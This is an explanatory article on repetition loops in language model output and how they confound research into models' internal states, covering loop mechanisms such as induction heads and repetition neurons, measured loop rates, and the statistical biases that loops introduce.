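# Repetition Loops as a Confound in Studies of Language Models' Internal States

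## What is a repetition loop, and how can it mislead a study?

A repetition loop is a stretch of a language model's output that repeats the same sequence over and over, exactly or nearly. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, have looped since their early days, and engineers have mostly treated loops as a defect to remove. Loops also complicate newer research into what goes on inside a model, including how uncertain it is, whether it is pursuing a goal, and whether its statements about itself correspond to anything in its computation. This research relies on the text a model writes and the numbers it computes while writing, and a loop changes both.

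In the summer of 2025, a programmer left Google's Gemini model to fix a compiler bug and came back to a log of more than twenty failed attempts. According to PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's 'cautiously optimistic'*, the log ended with Gemini calling itself a disgrace to its profession, its species and the planet, and then repeating "I am a disgrace" 86 times. Google's Logan Kilpatrick called the behavior an "annoying infinite looping bug" in a post that appears in Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* (2025). A reader of the log might instead infer from the repetition that the statement reflected something deep, or at least lasting, in the model.

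Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, trained a model on a large corpus of human text and had it always choose the most probable next word. It got stuck repeating a sentence that placed the South Crater on the southern edge of the northern highlands. Nobody would conclude that the model was preoccupied with the crater. Gemini's loop has the same form, so its 86 repetitions of "I am a disgrace" are weak evidence about the model's internal state. Calling the loop a bug still doesn't explain the first "I am a disgrace" or the increasingly despondent log entries before it, whose wording kept changing.

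### How a model writes text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most chatbots run on autoregressive models, which write one token at a time and read their own earlier tokens as input for the next. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...*, describes this process with figures for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model turns every token in its context (the text so far) into a vector of 768 numbers and passes these vectors through 12 layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called a hidden state, or activation, and researchers who study a model's internals usually measure these hidden states. Within each layer, a step called attention computes weights for each token over itself and all earlier tokens,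 then mixes in information from them in proportion to those weights.

From the last token's final hidden state the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, and a low one concentrates them on the most likely tokens. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is zero bits when one token has all of the probability, and would be 15.6 bits if GPT-2 small rated every token in its vocabulary equally likely. The confidence that researchers infer from low entropy applies only to the next token, so a model can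 be nearly certain that the next word is "disgrace" without being certain of anything about disgrace.

The software then picks a token, adds it to the end of the context, and runs the model again on the longer text. This feedback makes loops possible. Once a model has written a sentence twice, its input contains that sentence twice, and the next token depends on that input.

With greedy decoding and a limited context, a loop is inevitable if generation runs long enough. A model can read at most some fixed number of tokens, so there are only finitely many possible contexts, and one must eventually recur. Greedy decoding always gives the same next token for the same context, so everything after that context must recur too. Pakniyat states formally that greedy text is ultimately periodic. Randomness makes it easier to leave a loop. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat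 and colleagues (2024) treated a model as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one, and tested a toy model with a vocabulary of two tokens and a context window of three. At temperature 2, the toy model settled into its long-run behavior after about 30 steps, whatever its starting point. At temperature 1 it needed about 300 steps, and at 0.2 it had still not settled after a million.

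The inevitability argument doesn't explain why loops appear early in a text. GPT-2 small, with a window of 1,024 tokens, has roughly $10^{4814}$ possible full contexts, so the guaranteed repeat could take a very long time to occur. No context can recur until the window is full, because each is one token longer than the last. Yet *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) reports loops within 300 tokens in Pythia, a family of small research models. Such loops arise because the model gives high probability to copying its recent text, partly through induction heads, which are attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it.

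### What counts as a loop

Mahaut and Franzon define a loop as follows. A sequence of tokens $w_1, w_2, \ldots$ loops with period $n$ if, from some position $T$ onward,

$$w_t = w_{t+n} \quad \text{for all } t \geq T.$$

The text before position $T$ can be anything. If each word and the full stop take one token, a loop that repeats "I am a disgrace." has a period of five. Real transcripts end, so studies can't check the condition for all $t$ and have to choose how many repetitions count as a loop.

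The definition describes only the text, so different mechanisms may produce identical loops. Mahaut and Franzon had Pythia write the same loops after an ordinary sentence and after a prompt that already contained the sequence twice. The model was confident from the start after the ordinary sentence, but its confidence began low and climbed after the repetitive prompt.

A loop that satisfies the formula is a verbatim loop. A semantic loop restates the same content in different words, and one often turns into the other. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenThinker-3 1.5B, a small model trained on a larger model's worked solutions. The problem was to pair the letters A to L into six two-letter words, each with its letters in alphabetical order, and find the probability that the last word on the sorted list contains G.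 The model counted the pairings correctly. Then it spent many paragraphs re-deriving, with varied phrasing, the fact that each word is its two letters in order. Finally it began repeating "the word is the same as the pair sorted" and never stopped.

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found the same order of events by looking at hidden states. They averaged the hidden states over each sentence, grouped the averages into 200 clusters, and tracked the cluster of each new sentence. The cluster labels began to cycle while the sentences still differed in wording. This suggests we could define a semantic loop by applying the formula above to clusters of meaning instead of tokens. The formula fits semantic loops less closely, since they can end by themselves. On another problem, OpenThinker-3 ran into a contradiction, restarted, and several times repeated the mistake that caused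 the contradiction, before making a new mistake and moving on.

Agents, which are models that act through tools such as a search function or a command line, can also repeat their actions. An action loop is a repeated tool call that returns an observation the agent already has. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It asked three times for the next unvisited server without ever marking one as visited, and got the same coordinates each time. Running the same test again after editing the code is not an action loop if the output has changed. A single repeat is enough, however long ago the agent made the original call, so a "looping" agent may have done something much milder than a model stuck on one sentence.

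Plenty of repetition is useful. A song's refrain comes back after a new verse, and a table repeats the same row format with new values. Someone who rechecks a step of arithmetic may write the same line twice, but the second line could have come out differently, and afterward the work moves on. As a rough test, repetition is useful if another pass adds information or could have changed what follows. No formula applied to the text alone can make this distinction. For example, the decimal expansion of 1/7 repeats 142857 forever, so a model that correctly carries out the long division will produce output that meets the definition of a verbatim loop.

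"Looped" transformers reuse their layers by design, refining their hidden states several times before producing each token, as *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) describes. Unlike a repetition loop, this cycle is in the computation, and the resulting text need not repeat.

### Three ways a loop misleads

A confound is a factor that affects both of the quantities a study relates, making them correlate even without the link the study infers. For example, grey hair and reading glasses are correlated because both become more common with age. A repetition loop can likewise affect both quantities in a study of a model's internal states.

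A repetition loop can mislead a study that relates a feature of the text to a statistic of the activations, because the loop can cause both. Dadfar (2026), in *When Models Examine Themselves*, asked a model for a thousand observations of its own processing and found that runs with more "loop" vocabulary had higher autocorrelation in their activations ($r = 0.44$ over 50 runs). The same pattern could appear if some runs had got stuck on a phrase containing one of those words. This autocorrelation compares each token with its immediate neighbor, though, so a repeated phrase raises it only if neighboring tokens in the phrase have activations of similar size.

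A loop can also multiply one observation into many. Duan and colleagues compared the hidden states of the same token from one pass of a loop to the next and found them almost identical in the later passes, so a dataset with one hidden state from each of 86 passes would have 86 rows and hardly more than one observation. The arithmetic is unforgiving. If $n$ measurements all correlate with one another at $\rho$, their average carries as much information as

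$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 86 measurements and a correlation of 0.9, that comes to 1.1. Even a correlation of 0.5 leaves fewer than two. An analyst who treats the 86 rows as independent at a correlation of 0.9 will report an error margin about nine times too narrow.

Discarding the looping runs is the obvious remedy, but it can mislead a study in a third way, because the remaining sample then depends on which runs looped. Pipis and colleagues found that OpenThinker-3 1.5B, with greedy decoding, looped in 51% of its runs on hard competition problems and 13% on easy ones. If a study started with equal numbers of each and dropped every looping run, 64% of the remaining runs would be on easy problems. The remaining runs would also make the model look more capable than it is. Across six models that Chen and colleagues tested as agents, 59.5% of looping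 runs failed on average, against 33.4% of the rest. The bias toward easy problems can also be reversed. Pipis and colleagues found that the Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on the easy problems, often because they reached the answer and then got stuck repeating it.

A statistician would use "confound" only when a loop is a common cause of the variables being studied. They would call it pseudoreplication when a loop multiplies observations, and selection bias when it determines which runs are kept. But the same stretch of text can cause all three problems, and fixing one can introduce another.

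### When a loop is not a confound

Repetition is a confound only when researchers use looping states as evidence of something else, such as a belief or a mood. Some researchers study the loops themselves. Duan and colleagues, for example, trained simple classifiers to tell looping hidden states from normal ones, and the classifiers were right at least 99% of the time. Repetition doesn't confound that result, because it is what the classifiers were trained to detect.

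Loops are harder to handle when the state under study causes them. Duan and colleagues trace many loops to an impasse, where the model can neither solve the problem nor stop trying. In a study of how models behave when they are stuck, those loops are part of the effect, and a researcher who deletes them loses the clearest examples of it.

Work on distress shows how hard it can be to tell these situations apart. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models impossible puzzles, rejected every answer, and had another model rate the distress in each response from 0 to 10. One response at the top of the scale ends by repeating "+ 100" over and over. The researchers also measured emotion internally, by how strongly the hidden states of Gemma, one of Google's open models, pointed toward emotion words. In one long conversation, the sadness score rose toward the end, as the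 output degenerated into repeated sad-face emojis. A string of sad faces could plausibly raise both the outside rating and the internal score, which would make the loop their common cause.

Other results from the same work suggest that repetition is not the full explanation. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced coherent, self-critical apologies that scored 7 without breaking down into repetition. In Gemma, averaged over 12 conversations, the internal scores for negative emotions were already high in the 20 tokens before the first emotional words appeared, so repetition of those words can't explain those scores. Soligo and colleagues also ran the text of the long conversation, including the sad faces, through a version of Gemma that they had trained to stay calm, and its scores for negative emotions stayed much lower. The repeated text therefore does not determine the scores by itself. It may still have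 inflated the sadness score at the end of the original run, and comparing readings from before and after the emojis began to repeat would test this.

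## How often do models loop, and what starts a loop?

Published loop rates range from zero to more than three-quarters of a model's responses, depending on the model, the prompts, the temperature and the definition of a loop. The most systematic figures are for reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer.

### Loop rates on competition problems

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school contest. They sampled 20 responses per model and problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, and counted a response as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times. Every model looped at low temperature, and looping declined as the temperature rose. The table gives the rates at temperature 0 and, where the researchers computed them, the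 rates under a much looser definition. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | 30 tokens, 20 times | 10 tokens, 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% | 89% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 74% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 64% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% | 84% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% | 72% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% | – |
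| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% | – |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% | – |

The looser definition mostly adds false positives, such as a solution that keeps using the same algebraic expression. The strict rates are less precise than 1,200 responses per model would suggest, because greedy responses to the same problem are often identical. If the effective sample size is 60, the number of problems, the 30% rate for OpenThinker3-1.5B has a standard error of about six percentage points, which is still far too small to explain the gap between 30% and 4%.

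That gap matters because the OpenThinker3 models were distilled from QwQ-32B, which means developers trained these smaller "student" models on text that QwQ, the larger "teacher", had written. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the extra loops to errors in learning. Larger models in the same family looped less, but size can't explain all of the variation, since R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is the same size as QwQ and looped about nine times as often.

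Models looped more on hard problems than on easy ones (51% against 13% for OpenThinker3-1.5B) in every family except Phi-4. To measure this, the researchers ranked the problems in each exam by the model's accuracy at temperature 0.8, then compared looping at temperature 0 on the five hardest and five easiest. Ranking at the higher temperature was sensible, because at temperature 0 a problem could look hard merely because the model looped on it. The effects of size and distillation reappeared on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions.

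### Loop rates in 2026

Newer models still loop. According to Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026), an early version of the company's LFM2.5-2.6B looped in 10.2% of its responses to hard math and coding prompts. Qwen3.5-4B looped in 22.9% with greedy decoding. The company's remedy, Antidoom, finds the token that begins the first repeat and trains the model to prefer other tokens at that position. It cut the rates to 1.4% and 1%, respectively.

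The tokens that most often began a loop in LFM2.5 were " the" (11.4%), " So" (4.5%), "Alternatively" (3.2%), "Wait" (2.6%) and " But" (2.5%). Together they began about a quarter of the loops, so a search for these five tokens would miss most loops.

Loops also occur at ordinary temperatures and on tasks that need no mathematics. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, asked Google's Gemma 4 models for long factual lists at temperature 0.7. When the smallest model listed the 88 constellations, its first 47 entries were mostly correct and the remaining 41 were all "Volans". Across eight such prompts, each of the four models looped in 10 to 14 of its 128 responses, with no clear trend by size. Reasoning before answering made little difference to how often the smallest model looped, but it raised the largest model's count from 1 in 64 responses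 to 13 in 64.

These rates depend heavily on the choice of prompts. In a second test, the Gemma models looped in 46 of 256 responses to reworded versions of four prompts already known to cause loops, but in none of 128 responses to requests for the US states or the chemical elements. Loop rates measured on any collection built around loops, such as LoopBench from Duan and colleagues, also depend heavily on which prompts it includes.

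The choice of detector can affect the measured loop rate just as much. Lazaridis and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-4B on 400 prompts from Liquid AI's collection and applied two detectors to the same responses. Liquid AI's detector, which flags a passage that repeats at least four times over at least 60 characters, flagged 181 responses (45%). Lazaridis and colleagues' own detector, which requires an exact repeat at the end of the response or four identical list entries in a row, flagged 74 (19%). A loop rate therefore means very little without details of how it was measured. These 2026 figures come from models with at most 31 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may behave differently.

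### Why an imperfect model gets stuck

Pipis and colleagues propose two mechanisms by which errors in learning lead to loops. They call one of them risk aversion, but it depends only on how probability is divided up and doesn't require the model to have any attitude to risk.

Suppose that at some point in a solution, the teacher's text moves on to the next useful step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. The restatement is easy to predict because the fact is already in the context. The useful step depends on the details of the problem, and the student can't distinguish the right one from four other candidates. The training loss depends on the logarithm of the probability the student gave to the text that came next, so the student minimizes its expected loss by giving the restatement 0.3 and splitting the other 0.7 equally among the five candidates, at 0.14 each. Greedy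 decoding then picks the restatement, even though the student gives a total probability of 0.7 to moving on.

In general, let the easy action have probability $p$ in the training text, and let there be $n$ hard actions that the student can't tell apart, each correct equally often. If the student gives the easy action probability $q_0$ and the hard ones $q_1, \ldots, q_n$, its average loss is

$$\ell = -p\log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i.$$

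The minimum is at $q_0 = p$ and $q_i = (1-p)/n$. Greedy decoding therefore picks the easy action whenever $n > (1-p)/p$. With $p = 0.3$, three indistinguishable candidates are enough.

One restatement can become a loop because it leaves the student with the same options and much the same information, so greedy decoding picks the restatement again. The student gives restatements a probability of 0.3, which is exactly their frequency in the training text. A loop of this kind is therefore poor evidence that the model "wants" to repeat itself, or even that it assigns repetition a higher probability than progress.

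The researchers tested the idea by training a small transformer (the standard architecture for language models) on walks through star-shaped graphs. Each graph has a start node that leads to a root, and five paths branch out from the root, one of which ends at the goal. At every node, the training walks moved toward the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. The only hard decision is which path to take at the root. With greedy decoding, the trained model often bounced between start and root, and it reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases, where picking a path at random would give 20%. (These figures come from a corrected version of the work, for which the researchers retrained the graph models after finding an error in how they had handled padding tokens.)

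The looping disappeared when the paths were shorter, which makes the right branch easier to learn, but it came back in smaller models. On a short-path task, a 12-layer model never returned from the root to the start, a two-layer model did so about 10 times per walk, and a one-layer model did so about 53 times.

Something similar seems to happen in real text. The researchers took OpenThinker3-1.5B's answer to the letter-pairing problem on which it had got stuck, and cut it off just where the final loop began. All five of the student's greedy continuations looped, and none of the teacher's did. They then sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and had GPT-5 check them for any of the key insights needed to solve the problem. GPT-5 found at least one insight in 34 of the teacher's 50 continuations and in 1 of the student's 50.

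The other mechanism, temporally correlated errors, doesn't require a hard decision. In this version of the graph task, the training walks chose a path from the root at random, followed it to the end, and returned to the root if the goal wasn't there. A perfect student would give each of the five paths a probability of 0.2, and the trained student's probabilities were off by a few hundredths. The same path ranked first on 80% of consecutive visits to the root, so greedy decoding kept following it, and the most-visited path in each walk averaged almost 12 visits. Errors this small would do little harm if a different path ranked first each time.

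Copying its own earlier choice might explain part of the model's bias, but not all of it. The second-ranked path also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, and greedy decoding never picks that path, so the model had no earlier choice of it to copy. This resembles OpenThinker3's behavior on the other contest problem, where it kept restarting and making the same mistake.

Hard decisions and correlated errors can also combine to make a model repeat a choice that has just failed. In a graph with ten paths, the training walks took the right one with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong ones with probability 0.125. Suppose a student can't tell the paths apart, except that it recognizes the wrong one it has just tried. Its best estimate is 0.125 for that path and about 0.097 for each of the other nine, which share the remaining 0.875. The failed path therefore has the highest probability,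 and greedy decoding takes it again.

Raising the temperature breaks up both kinds of loop, but it compensates only for small errors. With correlated errors, walks at temperature 1 were about as short as a perfect learner's. When the hard decision was at the root and the training walks sometimes explored wrong paths, walks at the same temperature averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. OpenThinker3 likewise wrote longer answers than its teacher, even at temperatures where it had mostly stopped looping.

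The graph experiments show that these mechanisms can cause loops, but not how much of the looping in real models they explain, because nobody can list every possible next step in a mathematical argument and measure its probability. A well-trained model can loop too. On the second contest problem, the researchers gave the teacher the student's text up to its final loop, by which point the student had already repeated itself several times. All five of the teacher's greedy continuations entered the same loop.

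### Training data or the trained network?

Researchers disagreed about the origin of loops well before reasoning models existed. Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, blamed language itself. Some words are likely to follow a great many others, so a text keeps returning to them. Fu and colleagues called these high-inflow words. They simplified a language model to a matrix $B$ that gives the probability of each word after each other word, and defined an average repetition probability:

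$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \operatorname{tr}\left(\frac{B^{2k}}{(\zeta n)^k}\right)$$

The trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, adds up the probabilities that each word returns to itself after $2k$ steps, and $\zeta n$ is the average number of words that can follow a given word. Greedy decoding leaves every word with one successor, so $\zeta n = 1$. Any cycle then adds to the sum forever, so $R$ becomes infinite. This explains why greedy decoding is the worst case, but real models use far more context than the previous word.

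Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, argued that models repeat themselves because their training text is repetitive. They measured repetition as the share of two-token sequences in a text that repeat an earlier one. They sorted each of five datasets by this measure, divided it into six parts, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output, and the models amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

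In a more direct test, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles while randomly hiding repeated phrases from its attention. The repeated share of its output fell from 47% to 10%, compared with 38% when they hid the same number of random tokens. High-inflow words mattered mainly when they were also repeated words. Hiding repeated phrases made the model worse at predicting real text, since ordinary writing repeats names and topics for good reasons and a model learns less from those repeats when some are hidden.

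This is strong evidence that the training data matter, but it doesn't rule out the network as a cause. Hiding repeated phrases during training also removes much of the signal that leads a network to develop copying mechanisms such as induction heads, so the resulting network changes along with the data.

A claim that "repeated data cause repetition" needs to specify whether passages recur across the training set or phrases recur within one text. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022) studied the first kind and found that it can damage copying. Few or very many duplicates did little harm, but the damage peaked in between. At the worst frequency, with 3% of the training tokens coming from duplicates, models copied a repeated paragraph about as well as models a third of their size, while their general performance fell far less.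 Their induction heads also deteriorated.

To address the dispute, Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared 17 existing models. Each run started with two random tokens. The model repeatedly added its most probable next token, with only the latest two tokens as input. Vera Zúñiga ran each model from 96 starting points and counted how many runs ended with the model repeating one token forever. In eight models, at least 30% of the runs ended this way, and a single token dominated the endpoints.

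The most useful comparison is between models trained on the same collection of text, the Pile. Pythia-160M got stuck on a repeating token from 43% of its starts, against 5% for GPT-Neo-125M, another transformer of similar size. The difference persisted in larger versions: the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo reached the newline character from 54% of its starts but never stayed there, while the Pythia models did stay. Training text and size evidently don't determine the outcome on this test. The cause of the difference is unknown, since the families also differ in other ways, including their training schedules.

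No one has shown that this test predicts loops in generated text. The test has a model read two tokens with no prompt, which is very unusual, and Vera Zúñiga reports that nine tokens of preceding text can change the result completely. When models were given the last 16 tokens, the repeating endpoints vanished in four of six models. The test also can't overturn the training experiments by Li and colleagues, because it compares finished models without changing their training.

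The training data and the network can both contribute to looping. QwQ rarely loops, so OpenThinker3, which was trained on its text, can't have learned to loop simply by seeing many loops. But reasoning text often restates earlier steps and starts over. On Pipis and colleagues' account, the data give the student an easy way to return to earlier steps, and the student's errors make returning the most probable next step. This would also help explain why the conventional versions of Qwen2.5-Math and Phi-4, whose training text probably contained less backtracking, barely looped.

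### Repetition when knowledge runs out

Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, treat repetition as one of several behaviors a model may fall back on when it lacks the knowledge to continue. They gave models 95 prompts that demanded more facts than exist, such as a list of 25 colors in the Olympic rings. Small Pythia models mostly repeated earlier answers, while larger ones made up more new answers. More training and training to follow instructions also shifted models from repeating answers to inventing them. When the researchers removed the number 25 from the prompts, the smaller models still averaged 16.4 repeated and 2.9 invented answers per list, compared with 9.7 and 6.2 for the larger models.

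Within a single list, models usually gave correct answers first, then invented ones, then repeats. The scoring partly explains this order, since an answer can't count as a repeat until it has appeared once, but it doesn't explain why invented answers tended to come before repeats.

The Gemma results partly fit this account. The list of constellations was mostly right until the model began repeating "Volans", and the models never looped on the US states, which they had presumably learned well. But the largest Gemma model looped in 5 of 8 attempts to list the episodes of *The Wire* when it reasoned first, and in none when it answered directly. Its stored knowledge was the same in both cases, so a gap in knowledge can't be sufficient to cause a loop.

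If a lack of knowledge starts even some loops, suppressing the loops can leave that cause in place. Ivgi and colleagues found that higher temperatures reduced repetition but produced more false answers and fewer correct ones. They also note that a model's output probabilities may not reflect its uncertainty once it has begun to repeat. A researcher who measures confidence inside a loop could therefore conclude that the model was confident, when a lack of knowledge had started the loop.

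### Why loops bias comparisons

Loops tend to be more common on hard problems, at low temperatures, and in small or distilled models. Studies often compare conditions that differ in these ways, so loops can affect some conditions more than others, whereas random noise would affect them all about equally.

In Liquid AI's benchmarks, LFM2.5 scored better at higher temperatures before Antidoom training. After the training had removed most of the loops, the model did best at low temperatures and its score dropped at temperature 1. The training may have had other effects, but the simplest explanation is that higher temperatures had helped mainly by preventing loops. If so, the earlier scores give little support to the common belief that randomness helps a reasoning model explore more solutions.

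Loops could also confound a study of hidden states. Suppose a researcher trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from hidden states, to tell whether OpenThinker3-1.5B is working on a hard problem or an easy one. With greedy decoding, about half of the hard runs would contain a loop, compared with one in eight easy runs. A probe that detected only repetition would do much better than chance, and the researcher might conclude that the model represents difficulty.

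## Why does a loop continue once it has begun?

Once a model has repeated a sentence, for whatever reason, it can easily predict what comes next by copying what followed the sentence before. Copying is the best-understood reason that loops continue. Researchers have traced it to particular attention heads and neurons, though mostly in small models, and have also found that different mechanisms can produce identical loops.

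### How induction heads copy text

The attention step in each layer has several attention heads, each of which computes its own weights over the earlier tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two heads in different layers together continue a repeated pattern. Suppose the context is "A B C A", where each letter stands for any token.

1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information from each token into the hidden state of the token after it. The hidden state at B now contains the information that A came just before.
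2. An induction head in a later layer, working at the final A, searches for hidden states that contain this information and finds a match at B.
3. The induction head therefore puts much of its attention on B.
4. It copies B's identity into the hidden state at the final A, which raises B's score and so its probability.

If the model then writes B, the same steps lead from B to C and from C back to A, so the two heads can keep "A B C" going for as long as the model runs. Without the previous-token head, the final A could match only the first A and not the token after it. This is why induction heads appear in models with two layers but not in models with one.

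The procedure works for any A and B, even in sequences that never occurred in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore define an induction head by its behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. It must attend to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current or recent tokens (prefix matching), and its output must raise the scores of the tokens it attends to (copying). The definition doesn't require a previous-token head, so a head in a large model can qualify even if it works differently.

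Induction heads matter for more than loops. Models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones because they have more context to draw on. Olsson and colleagues call this improvement in-context learning. They followed 34 models through training and found that most of the improvement appeared in a brief early phase, just as induction heads formed. Switching off the heads in small models removed much of the improvement. For large models, they had only correlational evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning.

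Later work supports the idea that models learn to copy because copying helps them predict ordinary text. For *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, researchers excluded from the training loss every token that an induction head could have predicted, so learning to copy did not lower the loss. The model's accuracy on repeated random tokens was 66% lower than an ordinary model's, and 89% lower in a stricter version of the experiment. This strengthens the suspicion that when Li and colleagues hid repeated phrases during training, their models looped less partly because they had learned to copy less.

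Other studies have complicated the two-head account. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) asked why models form several induction heads, and identified three smaller subcircuits that interact to produce them. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) discusses an experiment in which Bansal and colleagues removed attention heads one by one from a model with 66 billion parameters, starting with the heads that scored lowest for copying. The model's total copying capacity fell almost linearly from the start, which suggests that nearly all of the heads contribute to copying. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models. Switching off a few induction heads might therefore stop a loop in a two-layer model but have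 little effect in a large one.

### Why each copy makes the next more likely

Induction heads explain why one copy of a sentence makes another more likely. *Learning to Break the Loop* measures how this effect grows with the number of copies. Xu and colleagues repeated a sentence 100 times, fed the result to a 750-million-parameter model, and recorded the probability of each word in each copy. They did this with 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 strings of random words.

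After a single copy, more than 90% of the words were more probable than they had been the first time. The average probability kept rising with further copies and then leveled off. This increase with repetition is called self-reinforcement. It also occurred with the random strings, so it doesn't require a sentence that makes sense or one the model would have written itself.

Context could explain some of the rise after the first copy, since the first copy had no text before it and almost any text about fruit makes "oranges" more likely. But a shared topic wouldn't explain why the probability keeps rising with later copies, or why it rises for random strings, which have no topic. A more plausible explanation is that the model had learned to copy names and phrases and applied the same skill to whole sentences. It couldn't have learned the effect from seeing many repeated sentences, because only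 about 0.02% of the sentences in its training text repeated the one before.

The probability of a repeated sentence rose faster and leveled off higher when the sentence was more probable to begin with. Greedy decoding produces sentences made of probable tokens, so a model is especially prone to repeating its own output. As the model repeated its sentence about the South Crater, the probability of "located" rose with almost every repetition.

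A simplified model of one induction head shows why the probability might rise and then level off. A head's attention weights must add up to 1. Suppose that, before this normalization, each earlier copy of the right token has weight $m$ and everything else in the context has a combined weight $r$. With $n$ copies, the right token gets $nm/(nm+r)$ of the head's attention. If full attention would raise the token's score by $g$, then at temperature 1 its probability $p_n$ satisfies

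$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,\exp\left(g\,\frac{nm}{nm+r}\right).$$

With $m = 1$, $r = 4$ and $g = 10$, a token whose probability starts at 1% rises to 7% after one copy, 22% after two, 72% after five and 98% after twenty, and it can never exceed 99.6%. A token that starts at 0.01% reaches only 29% after twenty copies and can never exceed 69%. The probability levels off because the head's attention to the token can't exceed 100%, and because a probability near 1 has little room to rise. These numbers are illustrative, but they reproduce the lower ceiling for unlikely sentences.

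The simplified model assumes that the head spreads its attention evenly over all the copies. Saanum (2025) tested real induction heads by giving Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from *Richard III* repeated seven times. One head spread its attention roughly equally over the copies, but another in the same layer attended more to the latest copy. Adding copies would have little effect on a head that attends almost entirely to the latest one, so the strength of self-reinforcement probably depends on the model's mix of heads.

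Self-reinforcement also has limits. When users ask a model to repeat a single word, it often drifts into unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to long repetitions disrupting the circuit behind attention sinks.

Training can also weaken self-reinforcement. Xu and colleagues trained their model further on artificially repeated sentences, with a loss that favored making each copy less probable than the last. The model repeated itself less and predicted ordinary text as well as before. However, when the training sequences were at most 150 tokens long, the probability of repetition rose again in longer texts. This suggests the model learned to resist repetition mainly at the lengths it had trained on. A developer who tests such a fix only on short outputs could easily miss loops that remain in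 longer ones.

### Neurons and features that promote repetition

After the attention step, each layer passes every token's vector through a small network whose intermediate values researchers call neurons. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for neurons that become more active when a loop begins. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models with 1.8 to 3.2 billion parameters. They then compared each neuron's average activation over the 30 tokens before the first repeat with its average over the 30 tokens after, and used the term "repetition neurons" for those with the largest increases.

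Only a few neurons became much more active during the loop. They were most common in the last layer, with a second cluster in the middle layers, and the activity of the strongest ones kept rising as the loop went on. This comparison alone can't show that they cause repetition. They could merely be responding to repeated text or, since the loop always came second, to a later position in the text.

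Hiraoka and Inui therefore took 100 new looping texts for each model and switched the neurons off from the first repeat onward by setting them to zero. This reduced the number of texts that looped by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, and worked better than switching off random neurons. In one text, Gemma-2B was listing the parts of a house and got stuck repeating "The driveway?" With 600 repetition neurons off, it ended the list there and continued in ordinary prose.

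They infer that these neurons account for roughly 30% of the repetition problem. The experiment doesn't quite support that figure, which could be too low if other components take over when the neurons are off. The intervention also began at the first repeat, so it tested whether turning the neurons off keeps a repeat from growing into a loop. Breaking a loop that has already run for 50 passes might be much harder.

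Switching the neurons on had a less specific effect. When the researchers added 1 to the neurons' activations partway through texts that hadn't looped, many began to loop, but switching on random neurons also caused many loops. With hundreds of repetition neurons on, two of the models also became very bad at predicting ordinary text, so some of the loops may have resulted from general damage. One example does look like copying, though, because Gemma-2B first finished its current sentence in a passage about sink drains and then began to repeat sentences it had written before the intervention.

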